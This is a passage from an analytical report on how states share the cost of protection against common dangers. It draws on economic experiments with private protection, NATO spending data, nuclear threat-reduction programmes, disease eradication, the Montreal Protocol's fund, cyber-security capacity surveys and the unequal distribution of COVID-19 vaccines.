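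Malthouse and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everybody has the same and rises as wealth becomes more concentrated. It rose from 0.10 to an average of 0.71. This is very high, because the usual formula gives a group of four a maximum of 0.75, when one member holds everything. The average leaves out groups that ended with nothing, and each unprotected player tends to push the figure up. The direction of the change, which was the same in every country, is better evidence than its size.

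How players had become rich made no difference. The share buying private protection was 47 per cent among those who had earned their position in a task, those who had drawn it in a lottery and those who did not know which had decided it. Differences between countries mattered somewhat. Players in countries that score high on "harmony" values, which favour accepting the world over mastering it, bought less private protection, while those in countries with more hierarchical values bought more. Levels of trust and income inequality explained neither outcome. These comparisons were exploratory, and with about 30 countries they can only be suggestive.

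Early contributions were associated with success almost everywhere. Each extra unit that a group contributed in the first round was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of reaching the shared solution. If that held over a larger range, ten extra units would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 74 per cent. Success was also more common in groups with more conditional cooperators, people who give more after others have given more. Neither result proves that early contributions cause success, since generous groups will both give more early and succeed more often. But the two results are consistent, because conditional cooperators could respond to early contributions by giving more themselves.

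### Why inequality hurts in some games and not in others

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether inequality makes cooperation harder. A review passage in *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* suggests that the effect depends on what is unequal. Differences in the resources that members can invest usually reduce cooperation, while differences in influence can increase it, because an influential member can curb free-riding and help the group coordinate. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* describes two opposing expectations about wealth. The rich may cooperate less because they can rely on themselves, or they may feel obliged to be generous.

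The private-protection games point towards the first, but mainly when the rich have an alternative to the shared solution. Gross and colleagues found no significant effect of unequal wealth when the shared solution was the only one and every member needed it. When private protection was available, the same inequality left poor players exposed. Much of the damage that inequality does may therefore go undetected in a threshold game without private protection. If the game includes it, unequal wealth may look harmful when much of the harm comes from unequal alternatives.

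A second possible explanation is that players may see unequal danger as an injustice that calls for help, but accept unequal wealth as a fact of life. Malthouse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which players supported the shared solution more when luck, rather than merit, had made some of them more vulnerable to the danger. Whether wealth came from luck or merit had no such effect. The experiments do not establish that players' views of injustice caused this difference.

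A group's history may also matter. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2020), in *Old habits die hard*, found that cooperation stayed low in groups that had experienced inequality, even after the inequality was reduced. If this applies to states, a transfer made after years of neglect may pay for equipment without restoring the willingness to cooperate.

### Votes to limit self-reliance

After each block of rounds, Gross and colleagues let players vote on whether to hand the final round's decision to an outsider, who would decide what each of the four contributed. The 61 outsiders received a flat fee and had no stake in the outcome. They favoured shared solutions and made the rich pay more of the cost, in effect using the common pool to redistribute from rich to poor.

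In unequal groups, 51 per cent of poor players and 37 per cent of rich players voted to hand the decision to outsiders. Groups agreed to do so only 30 per cent of the time. With two rich and two poor members, a majority needs at least one rich vote. It is surprising that barely half of the poor players voted for a change that would have helped them, but they did not learn what the outsiders had decided until the experiment was over.

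By contrast, Gross and Böhm (2020), in *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, let groups vote on whether to abolish private protection altogether. In two preregistered studies, groups voted overwhelmingly to do so. Cooperation then rose and inequality fell, especially between members who had differed in their ability to protect themselves.

The contrast may arise partly because abolishing private protection leaves players in control of their own money and assures each of them that the others can't leave, while handing the decision to an outsider gives up that control. Even a rich player might accept abolition, because it makes a shared arrangement more likely. As the table above shows, at a price of 65 such a player keeps more in any of the shared arrangements than alone. The same reasoning fits the fall in support for abolition as private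 protection became cheaper, since the rich then have more to give up.

It may also matter that the players chose the restriction themselves. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* reports an experiment in which 40 groups drew on a shared resource under conservation rules. Groups that had voted on their rules and could enforce them with fines cooperated most, and they continued to cooperate after the experimenters removed the fines. Groups that had fines but no vote cooperated least, and their cooperation deteriorated once the fines stopped. Other experiments have found the opposite, including one in which students and workers in China cooperated most under an imposed rule.

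States would find it harder than the players did to enforce such a vote. In the experiment, the computer removes the private option once a group has voted, but a government can only promise not to build its own defences, and it could break that promise later. Harstad's account of climate agreements, which may need to limit adaptation, raises the same difficulty. For many security risks, limiting national defences would also be dangerous, because states would have nothing to fall back on if the common protection failed.

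### From students to governments

The sums at risk in all these games were tiny. Gross and colleagues paid €0.50 for every 100 points, so a poor player's endowment in a round was worth 30 cents, and only if the experimenters drew that round for payment. Players earned an average of €11.60 for an hour, more than half of which was a fixed fee. A government with lives at stake might take more care to avoid a near miss, but it might also pay more for certainty and so buy its own protection sooner. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

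The 34-country study largely rules out the possibility that the rich players' behaviour was peculiar to the Netherlands. It is weaker evidence about officials, who, unlike the student players, have training, advisers and long dealings with the same counterparts, and spend other people's money. A finance minister also has to explain to voters why money is going abroad while services at home are short of funds, and may find a visible national defence easier to justify than an equally useful payment to a neighbour. None of the games includes this accountability to voters, which probably makes private protection more attractive to governments than to students.

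Players also knew the target for shared protection and the price of private protection, and both worked perfectly once paid for. States rarely know how much protection is enough. Their own defences are also imperfect, which gives a rich state a reason to help its neighbours. The games omit that reason, so they probably exaggerate how completely the rich would withdraw when dangers easily cross borders. They also omit displacement, since buying private protection left less money for the common pool but did not divert an attacker to the neighbours.

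Unlike most of these players, governments can talk to each other, which is a large advantage. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in a game of this kind did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Communication did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders, but it made cooperative players more willing to persist when the group had fallen behind. Diplomacy may therefore do more to keep willing states contributing than to persuade unwilling ones to start.

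In both of the Leiden experiments, every player saw what every other player had contributed after each round. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six students could pay towards climate protection, either anonymously or under a pseudonym that the others would recognise in a later game. The students gave substantially more when the others could see their contributions. States often hide what they spend on security and where their weak points are, sometimes for good reason, but this removes some of the pressure to contribute.

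Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society about the unequal-groups experiment, objected that people in real life must pay taxes for public services even if they use private ones. This is a sound objection to applying the result to schools or hospitals, but it applies much less to states, because a rich government that has bought its own protection can stop contributing to everyone else's.

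## Spending records: who has paid for alliances and security programmes

NATO's members have reported their defence spending for more than 60 years, which provides a long record for testing whether real governments free-ride. The figures show what each state spent but not why, and economists still disagree about how to interpret them. Spending is easier to interpret in programmes where richer states paid to secure a particular weak link, because the money had a stated purpose and somebody usually checked what it bought.

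### NATO in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 data on 14 NATO members to test the exploitation hypothesis, which holds that larger allies carry a disproportionate share of the burden. They ranked the members by national product and by the share of it that went to defence. The rank correlation was 0.490, where 1 would be an exact match and zero would be no relationship. Chance alone would produce a correlation that high less than one time in twenty. Larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence, and higher income per head did not explain the pattern.

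| Member | National product, 1964 ($ billion) | Share spent on defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Portugal, the largest exception, had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but devoted the second-largest share of it to defence, because it was fighting to keep Angola. Leaving it out would raise the correlation to 0.73. The theory allows for private benefits like Portugal's, but the United States also had national reasons to spend, since it had forces and interests all over the world. Leaving out the United States instead would lower the correlation to 0.36, too weak to count as evidence with so few countries. The 1964 figures therefore cannot show how much the United States was spending for its allies' benefit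 and how much for its own.

### A bill split in advance

Olson and Zeckhauser found a better comparison in NATO's shared depots and pipelines, because the members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. In 1960 the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined national income and 74 per cent of their combined military budgets, but it paid only 37 per cent of the infrastructure bill. Norway, with 0.5 per cent of the income, paid 2.2 per cent. Across the 14 members, the correlation between national income and the share of it spent on infrastructure was −0.538, meaning that members with smaller incomes tended to spend a larger share.

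The allies and the enemy were the same in both cases, which makes it more likely that the rule for splitting costs explains the difference. But the cases also differed in other ways. The depots and pipelines stood in continental Europe, earned foreign currency for the host countries and eventually became their property. The sums were also small, so a minor ally could appear generous without spending much.

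The United Nations sets each member's contribution by a formula, and a member that fell behind risked its prestige and some of its membership rights. Even so, Olson and Zeckhauser found that among 97 members in 1961, larger economies did better at meeting or exceeding their required contributions, with a correlation of 0.404.

### Why the pattern faded

The pattern of 1964 did not last. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, report that Sandler and Forbes found a correlation of 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.635 for 1960 using other data, which shows how much a ranking of so few countries depends on the source. Sandler and Forbes linked the decline to NATO's change of strategy in 1967. Until then, the alliance had relied mainly on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protected all members at once. The new strategy of "flexible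 response" gave conventional forces a larger role, and troops guarding one border do less to protect allies elsewhere.

In what economists call the joint product model, defence spending produces private benefits as well as shared ones. Shimizu's *Economics of Alliances* (2015) describes the model as a generalisation of the original theory. Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. For example, a defence that shields American cities also makes an American promise to fight for Denmark more believable, because keeping that promise would expose the United States to less damage.

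We can also learn little about how allies' efforts combine from a correlation between size and spending. In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994) devised a test of the best-shot rule against the weakest-link rule. They applied it to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente before 1914, and to NATO and the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War. Under the best-shot rule, the others lose nothing when a small ally buys no tanks, while an alliance in which everybody spends little may contain no free riders if the weakest-link rule applies.

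### Cutting back or failing to keep up

Many later studies examine how one member's spending responds when others change theirs. Their findings depend on how they define free-riding. Under one definition, an ally free-rides if it cuts its spending when others raise theirs. Under a broader one, it free-rides if it fails to keep pace with their increases. Suppose the United States raises its spending by 10 per cent. An ally that cuts its budget from $30 billion to $29 billion is free-riding under both definitions, while one that raises its budget by 3 per cent is free-riding only under the broader one.

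Plümper and Neumayer use the stricter test. For 12 members between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much each one's military spending grew in response to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in the years when it outran American growth. An ally could make up for ignoring American growth by responding strongly to Soviet growth, so they added the two responses and called any total below 1 free-riding. Using spending growth removes much of the distortion from America's worldwide commitments, which affect the size of its budget more than the yearly change.

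By this measure, almost every member free-rode. Only Portugal, at 1.12, clearly passed, and it would have failed on its democratic years alone. West Germany scored 0.63 but passed one of the alternative versions of the test, so its case is uncertain. Norway scored 0.51, Denmark 0.37 and Italy 0.16. The scores were unrelated to the size of a member's economy, which contradicts the exploitation hypothesis in its usual form. Excluding Portugal, members close to a Warsaw Pact country free-rode less.

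Britain had the lowest score, −0.36, although its defence share in 1964 was the third-highest in the alliance. It was giving up its empire and the forces that went with it. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method can misplace a country that started from an unusually high or low level, and Britain seems to be such a case.

Studies that look for cuts in spending have also found free-riding. In *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, George and Sandler (2018) weighted each ally's spending by its closeness to the others, reasoning that a neighbour's army protects a country better than a distant one. They found that free-riding was prevalent over the whole period and in the two shorter periods they tested. In *Net spills among NATO allies* (2022), they found that members were relying on allies near Russia, but thought a growing sense of danger had begun to reverse this. In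 *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) broke spending down by type and found that free-riding was greatest in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel. This may be because an ally's aircraft can fly to a neighbour's defence, while soldiers' wages also support jobs at home.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, object that such studies treat each year separately, although budgets change slowly. Their model lets a member's spending depend on what it spent the year before. For 1975 to 2021, the older method implied that a member cuts its spending by 0.046 per cent when all the others raise theirs by 1 per cent. In their own model, the immediate cut was only 0.016 per cent, but if the others' increase was permanent, the cut grew to between 0.21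 and 0.31 per cent over 15 years, depending on the period studied.

They conclude that complaints about free-riding may have been partly justified. But the effect is small compared with what the theory predicts. If an ally spends $5 billion and the others together spend $100 billion, a 1 per cent rise by the others adds $1 billion, and the ally eventually cuts its own spending by about $10 million to $16 million, or less than 2 cents for each extra dollar. In the earlier numerical examples of pooled protection, a state that was still contributing cut its spending by between 50 cents and a dollar for each extra dollar from the others.

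Other researchers find no cuts. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) finds that, from 1970 onwards, when American military spending rose unexpectedly by 1 per cent of national output, NATO allies raised their own by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of output over the next four years. This is evidence against cuts, but it could still be free-riding by Plümper and Neumayer's standard. If the American share rose from 6 to 7 per cent and an ally's from 3 to 3.15 per cent, American spending would have grown by a sixth and the ally's by only a twentieth.

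In 2021, Alley looked beyond NATO at 204 alliances between 1919 and 2007. According to *Net spills among NATO allies*, he found little evidence of free-riding and attributed low spending to having capable allies or to savings from pooling and specialising. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* also points more to efficiency than to free-riding as the reason countries with more defence agreements spend less.

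*Net spills among NATO allies* examines seven members from 1971 to 2022. It classes the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany as net providers of security, and Italy, Greece and Turkey as net receivers. But it measures how well changes in the share of one country's military budget spent on equipment predict changes in another's, and a country's share can be predictable even if the country receives no protection.

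These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Allies seldom match an American spending increase in full, and they seldom cut their own spending by nearly as much as others add. The claim that the smallest members free-ride most is much weaker, because it rests largely on comparisons of spending shares.

### The 2025 pledge

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2 per cent of its GDP on defence. Leaders repeated the commitment at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending* reports that in 2025 every ally declared spending at or above that level. It therefore took 19 years and a large war in Europe for every member to meet the guideline, which carried no penalty.

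By then, leaders had replaced it. At The Hague in 2025, they promised to spend 5 per cent by 2035, of which 3.5 per cent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5 per cent is for related spending, such as cyber security, pipelines and bridges strong enough for heavy military vehicles. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* adds that in 2029 the members will review the balance and pace of spending.

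NATO's European members and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, or 2.33 per cent of their combined GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. That was about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and, after inflation, more than double the 2014 figure. American spending fell from $850 billion to $838 billion. The United States had 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP and supplied 60 per cent of its spending, compared with 60 and 71 per cent among the 14 members of 1964. The gap between the two shares has narrowed a little, and the American figure still includes forces that serve purposes outside NATO.

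If American spending stayed flat, the other allies would have to raise theirs by about 8 per cent a year to match it by 2030. The Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2026) thinks they could overtake the United States by the end of the decade, but its forecast was made with ChatGPT and mainly extends past growth.

Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had already passed 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2025, while Spain, Canada and Belgium stood at 2 per cent. Lithuania and Latvia are among the smallest economies in the alliance. This pattern fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding about nearness to the enemy and Olson and Zeckhauser's broader claim that the member who values protection most pays most. But if high spending is itself the evidence that a state values protection, the broader claim can hardly be disproved. Testing it requires a separate measure of what each state stands to lose.

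The increase does not show that pledges work, either, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American threats to do less for Europe and the pledge itself all pushed spending up.

### What a low share can hide

A state may spend a low share of its national product on defence because it is free-riding, but there are several other possible reasons, such as feeling safe. Belgium may be as content at 2 per cent as Poland is well above 3.5 if it considers the danger distant. Lanoszka complains in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that the charge of free-riding is common although nobody is clear about what it means.

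Budgets also record what governments spend rather than how much protection they provide. If one country pays 50,000 professional soldiers $50,000 each, its wage bill is $2.5 billion. A neighbour that conscripts the same number and pays them $10,000 each reports $0.5 billion. Its conscripts bear the difference in lost earnings, but the official figures make the neighbour look like the free rider.

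Some contributions to an alliance do not appear in defence budgets. NATO excludes civil defence from its definition of defence expenditure, so a shelter that would limit deaths in an attack does not count. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a small ally may also contribute by giving way on alliance policy. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and its allies valued that promise more than they would have valued a larger share of its national product going to defence.

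A high share can mislead in the same way, as Portugal's did. The 1.5 per cent for related spending adds to this problem, because a government can count a bridge it would have built anyway. Showing that a state is free-riding requires knowing what it would have spent if its allies had provided less, and no budget contains that figure.

### American money for Soviet weapons

The intention is much clearer when one state pays directly for another's security. The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All four were in economic crisis, and a theft from any of them would have endangered countries far away. The United States responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress first allowed the Defense Department to use up to $400 million from its existing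 budget, less than 0.2 per cent of American defence spending, and later voted several hundred million dollars in most years.

The money paid for cutting up missiles, submarines and bombers and for better security at weapons stores, while the Energy Department ran a parallel effort to protect uranium and plutonium. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. Besides the cost of removal, Ukraine had bargained for and obtained reactor fuel and written assurances about its borders, which Russia broke in 2014.

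All the American money was voluntary, and so was a 2002 promise by the G8 group of large economies to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for similar work, half of it from the United States. Congress attached conditions, and American auditors could check how recipients used the equipment, though Russia kept them out of some sensitive buildings. Even with audits, the United States spent roughly $100 million on a plant to dispose of missile fuel before learning in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Critics also complained that American help freed Russian money for new weapons, the same kind of offset that economists expect when one contributor to a pooled good pays another.

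The cooperation broke down over trust while funding was still available. In 2012, Russia, by then much richer, said it would not renew the agreement in its existing form, and a narrower one followed in 2013. At the end of 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and Western states had imposed sanctions, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on guarding nuclear material. The programme's dismantling of submarines was permanent, but alarms and guards need upkeep every year, and American specialists could no longer check whether Russia was providing it.

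### Inspectors and guards at the IAEA

The IAEA, a model for some proposed AI agencies, addresses two related dangers and funds its work on each differently. Its safeguards inspectors check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The weak link there is any state that might cheat, and much of the inspection work takes place in rich countries with large nuclear industries. Its nuclear security work addresses theft by outsiders or staff, where the weak link is a badly guarded site such as Vinca.

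Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency pay for nuclear safeguards through compulsory contributions, which follow the UN scale with a discount for poorer states. In the early 2020s, safeguards cost around €150 million a year, and the United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. Compulsory contributions gave the agency a fairly predictable income, but from the mid-1980s until 2003 the main contributors allowed the budget almost no growth after inflation, although the amount of material to inspect kept rising.

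Most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's security work depends on the Nuclear Security Fund, which it set up in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks. Contributions are voluntary, usually total tens of millions of euros a year, and pay for training, equipment and advice. Donors often specify how the agency may spend their money, so the budget reflects their priorities as well as the sites' needs, and long-term planning is difficult.

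The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards inspections. No state has a comparable duty to accept inspections of its nuclear security, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to review a country's guards and fences only when its government invites them.

Compulsory inspection also depends on the inspected state's continued consent. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. More money for the IAEA would not have restored access in either case.

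### The last mile of smallpox eradication

Smallpox was close to a pure weakest-link danger, since one infected country could reinfect all the others. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, but the campaign made slow progress until governments financed a more intensive one in 1967. The disease was then endemic in about 30 countries, mostly poor ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) provided about $2.4 million a year from its members' compulsory contributions, a sum they had approved with only two votes more than required.

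The rest of the $98 million in international assistance was voluntary. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supported the campaign in West and Central Africa. When an outbreak spread from the Indian town of Jamshedpur in 1974, Tata, which ran the steelworks there, supplied staff and money to contain it.

The results of smallpox eradication were unusually easy to check because the disease leaves visible marks and has no animal host. Search teams went from house to house, and international commissions certified a country only after two years without a case. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case.

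Governments could still hide smallpox for a time. Iran concealed outbreaks that began in 1970, and the infection spread through Iraq to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people and killed 35 in 1972. The Yugoslav government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it, which cost far more than acting on an early warning from Iran would have. After the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, no further spending was needed except on precautions against the virus that laboratories still held.

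The WHO's earlier campaign against malaria did not reach that point. It began in 1955 with heavy American support, but the United States ended its special contributions in 1963, and in 1969 the WHO gave up its plan for worldwide eradication within a fixed time. In Sri Lanka, cases had fallen to fewer than 20 in 1963, but a new epidemic had caused more than half a million by the end of the decade. Money was not the only cause, as insecticide-resistant mosquitoes and an early end to spraying also contributed. But a programme looks least necessary when it has nearly eliminated a disease, and stopping it then can undo the most progress.

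### A treaty that pays for compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most of these chemicals at the time, but China and India planned to make millions of refrigerators with them, which could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Both stayed outside the treaty until its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund.

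The fund pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of doing without the chemicals, not the whole cost of a new factory. Richer members contribute according to the UN scale. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined, which they did. It has received more than $4 billion since 1991, and in 2023 members agreed on $965 million for the next three years. Developing countries hold half the seats on its governing committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both donors and recipients. This gives recipients some assurance that donors will not change the terms alone.

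A country that signs a long-term agreement with the fund receives its money in instalments, usually after independent auditors have verified how much of the chemicals it still uses. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with states outside it, which gave states a reason to join. Scientists can monitor emissions without permission by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

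The fund's rule for which countries could receive money excluded some that needed it. Russia and several of its neighbours counted as developed countries, so they owed contributions and could not draw on the fund, even though their economies had collapsed. They fell behind on payments and on phasing out the chemicals. Donors then paid through other channels, including a World Bank scheme to close the Russian factories that made them, and production there ended in 2000.

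### What the successes share, and what is missing

In the smallpox, ozone and early disarmament programmes, the main donors had a strong interest of their own and paid little compared with what they stood to lose. The recipients also gained something they wanted and usually paid part of the cost. Donors could measure results by counting cases, dismantled submarines or tonnes of chemicals. Programmes with compulsory contributions did not consistently do better. Such contributions gave the Multilateral Fund a steady income, but most of the international money for smallpox was voluntary, and the IAEA's assessed budget stagnated for almost two decades.

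The kind of task seems to matter at least as much. Eradication and dismantling can be finished, and their results largely last even if the donor and recipient later fall out. Guarding and inspection have to continue indefinitely, so any new government can stop paying or withdraw its consent. Successful one-off projects are therefore weak evidence that states will keep paying for each other's guards for decades.

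These cases also make cooperation look easier than it is, because only programmes that exist leave spending records. Suppose states consider ten joint programmes, drop seven because nobody will pay, and complete the other three. Anyone who studies only programmes with a budget will find three successes out of three. The malaria campaign only partly corrects this bias, since it too had a powerful donor and willing recipients, and it did begin. Researchers cannot compare the successes with proposals that governments dropped before anyone wrote them down.

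## Surveys and two episodes: who is protected and who stays exposed

Budgets alone cannot show how well protected a state is. Cyber security is one of the few fields where researchers have directly compared the defences of rich and poor countries, mostly by asking governments and companies what they have in place. The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and the 2026 release of AI models that can find software flaws show who was protected first when a new kind of protection was scarce or restricted.

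### Defensive capacity and national income

The broadest comparison is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. It scores 193 states and Palestine on their laws, technical bodies, national strategies, training and cooperation.

One item is whether a country has a national incident response team, specialists who warn organisations about attacks and help them recover. Such teams exist in 89 per cent of high-income countries, 70 per cent of upper-middle-income, 67 per cent of lower-middle-income and 46 per cent of low-income ones. A low-income country is about five times as likely as a high-income one to have no team. Countries in general scored best on laws and worst on technical measures and training. We would expect this if money and staff are the obstacle, since passing a law on computer crime costs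 far less than running a team of specialists round the clock. The ITU reports that many of the 105 countries in the third and fourth of its five tiers are short of staff, equipment and steady funding.

Low income does not rule out a high score, however. The New Times' *Rwanda has shined in new cybersecurity index, but what informs ITU rankings* lists five African countries among the 46 in the top tier: Rwanda, Mauritius, Ghana, Kenya and Tanzania. Rwanda, a low-income country, scored 98 per cent. Either a determined government can make up for a lack of money, or the index gives a lot of credit for cheap measures. The ITU acknowledges that it records whether a measure exists, not how good it is. For example, 132 countries have a national cyber security strategy, but only 85 of these cover critical infrastructure and include an action plan and two other recommended elements. Governments supply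 much of the information themselves, although the ITU checks their evidence. The ITU collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* schedules the next edition for late 2027.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked narrower questions about banking in 51 emerging and developing economies. The World Economic Forum's *How can companies manage the increase in cyberthreats* (2023) reports that 56 per cent of the central banks or supervisors had no national cyber strategy for the financial sector, and 42 per cent had no dedicated rules on cyber security or technology risk. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, adds that 68 per cent had no specialised risk unit among their supervisors and 64 per cent did not require banks to test their defences.

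These answers are harder to inflate than a general claim to be well prepared, because a rule or a unit either exists or doesn't. They still don't show how well any bank is protected, since a large bank may follow its foreign parent's standards whatever the local law requires. In a 2024 article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the IMF gave a reason for having rules: a firm may not fully count the harm that an attack on it would do to the rest of the financial system. This is the same spillover as in the interdependent security game, but within one country.

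### How organisations rate themselves

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports how organisations rated their cyber resilience, or their ability to limit the damage an attack does to their main work. The table gives results for the world and five of the seven regions.

| Region | Resilience above requirements (%) | Resilience insufficient (%) | Missing critical skills (%) |
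|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 8 | 32 | 63 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12 | 25 | 65 |
| South Asia | 9 | 15 | 43 |
| North America | 24 | 14 | 48 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40 | 13 | 47 |
| World | 19 | 17 | 49 |

Organisations in sub-Saharan Africa were nearly twice as likely as the world average to call their resilience insufficient, and less than half as likely to say it exceeded their requirements. But each organisation judged itself against its own requirements. A bank that must restore payments within an hour may call its resilience insufficient even though its defences are stronger than those of a satisfied firm whose customers would tolerate a week's outage.

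In the Middle East and North Africa, confidence did not match capacity. Organisations there gave themselves by far the highest ratings, yet they were about as likely as North American ones to lack critical skills. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 Regional Analysis Middle East and North Africa* (2026) reports that 85 per cent also trusted their country to respond to an attack on critical infrastructure, compared with 37 per cent worldwide. The Forum warns that it had fewer respondents there than in other regions. When African respondents were asked the same question a year earlier, 36 per cent had no confidence in their country's response and another 36 per cent were confident or very confident, according to ADF's *Forecast Warns of Cyberattacks Against Key Infrastructure* (2025).

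The question about skills is more concrete, and sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America do worst on it by a wide margin. They also have the highest shares of organisations reporting insufficient resilience, so modesty probably does not fully explain their poor ratings. The mix of organisations that responded may still explain part of the gap. The World Economic Forum found that small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience, and that 37 per cent of non-governmental organisations did so, compared with 11 per cent in the private sector. A region whose respondents are mostly small or non-commercial would look weak even if national income made no difference.

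### Losses, under-reporting and digital dependence

Weak defences do not necessarily mean large losses, because losses also depend on how often attackers try and how much they can take or disrupt. *Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in Financial Sector* (2026) cites industry studies in which scams cost developing economies a larger share of their GDP, while individual losses are higher in advanced economies. Both can be true because incomes differ. For example, a $1,000 loss is 2 per cent of a $50,000 income, while a $100 loss is 5 per cent of a $2,000 income.

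Rich countries also have more to disrupt. A cyberattack in August 2025 on Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, stopped its production for five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Few poor countries have a company whose failure could cost as much, although a smaller loss may be harder for them to bear.

Comparisons of recorded losses are unreliable because many victims don't report them. In the IMF's survey, 54 per cent of supervisors had no dedicated system for reporting cyber incidents. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks, but the richer one records 60 and the poorer one records 15. The poorer country would then look four times as safe. Even a recorded incident may be missing from the loss figures. In July 2024, ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) hit a company that served small banks in rural India. According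 to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, nearly 300 institutions lost their payment systems and customers could not withdraw cash, yet nobody reported a financial loss.

A country that does little online has less to lose, which protects some poor states for now. In 2024 the ITU put the number of people offline at 2.6 billion, most of them in developing countries. That protection is shrinking as people connect. ADF reports that Africa had 181 million internet users in 2014 and 646 million about a decade later. The ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) finds that connectivity is improving fastest in low-income and lower-middle-income economies. If connections grow faster than the supply of trained staff, exposure will rise even though defences are improving.

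Low digital use across a country can also hide heavy dependence on one supplier, as with the Indian banks. If most people pay through the same mobile phone service, an attack on it can stop trade even where few households own a computer.

Poorly defended organisations can also endanger richer ones. In 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to accounting software that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The code, known as NotPetya, spread through the internal networks of multinational firms with offices there. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, estimated its loss at up to $300 million. In the 2026 survey, 65 per cent of large companies named weaknesses among suppliers and other outside firms as one of their greatest challenges, up from 54 per cent the year before.

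Organisations check their partners more often than they prepare with them. The World Economic Forum found that 66 per cent assess their suppliers' security, but only 27 per cent rehearse incidents or recovery with partners. At one of its meetings, 34 per cent of the experts surveyed worked for organisations that gave smaller or poorer ones formal help with security. People who attend such meetings are probably more willing to help than most.

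### COVID-19 vaccines in 2021

In the vaccine episode, researchers could count doses instead of relying on governments' assessments of themselves. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) reports orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had already ordered 51 per cent of these doses. They had about 3.5 doses on order per inhabitant, roughly six times as many as the rest of the world.

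Ordering too much was a sensible precaution for each buyer, because nobody knew which vaccines would work. The orders also helped to pay for trials and factories that later supplied everybody. But production was limited in early 2021, so the first buyers' orders made others wait longer. In April 2021 the WHO reported that more than 87 per cent of the 700 million doses given had gone to high-income and upper-middle-income countries, and 0.2 per cent to low-income ones. In high-income countries, almost one person in four had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries. By the end of the year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries.

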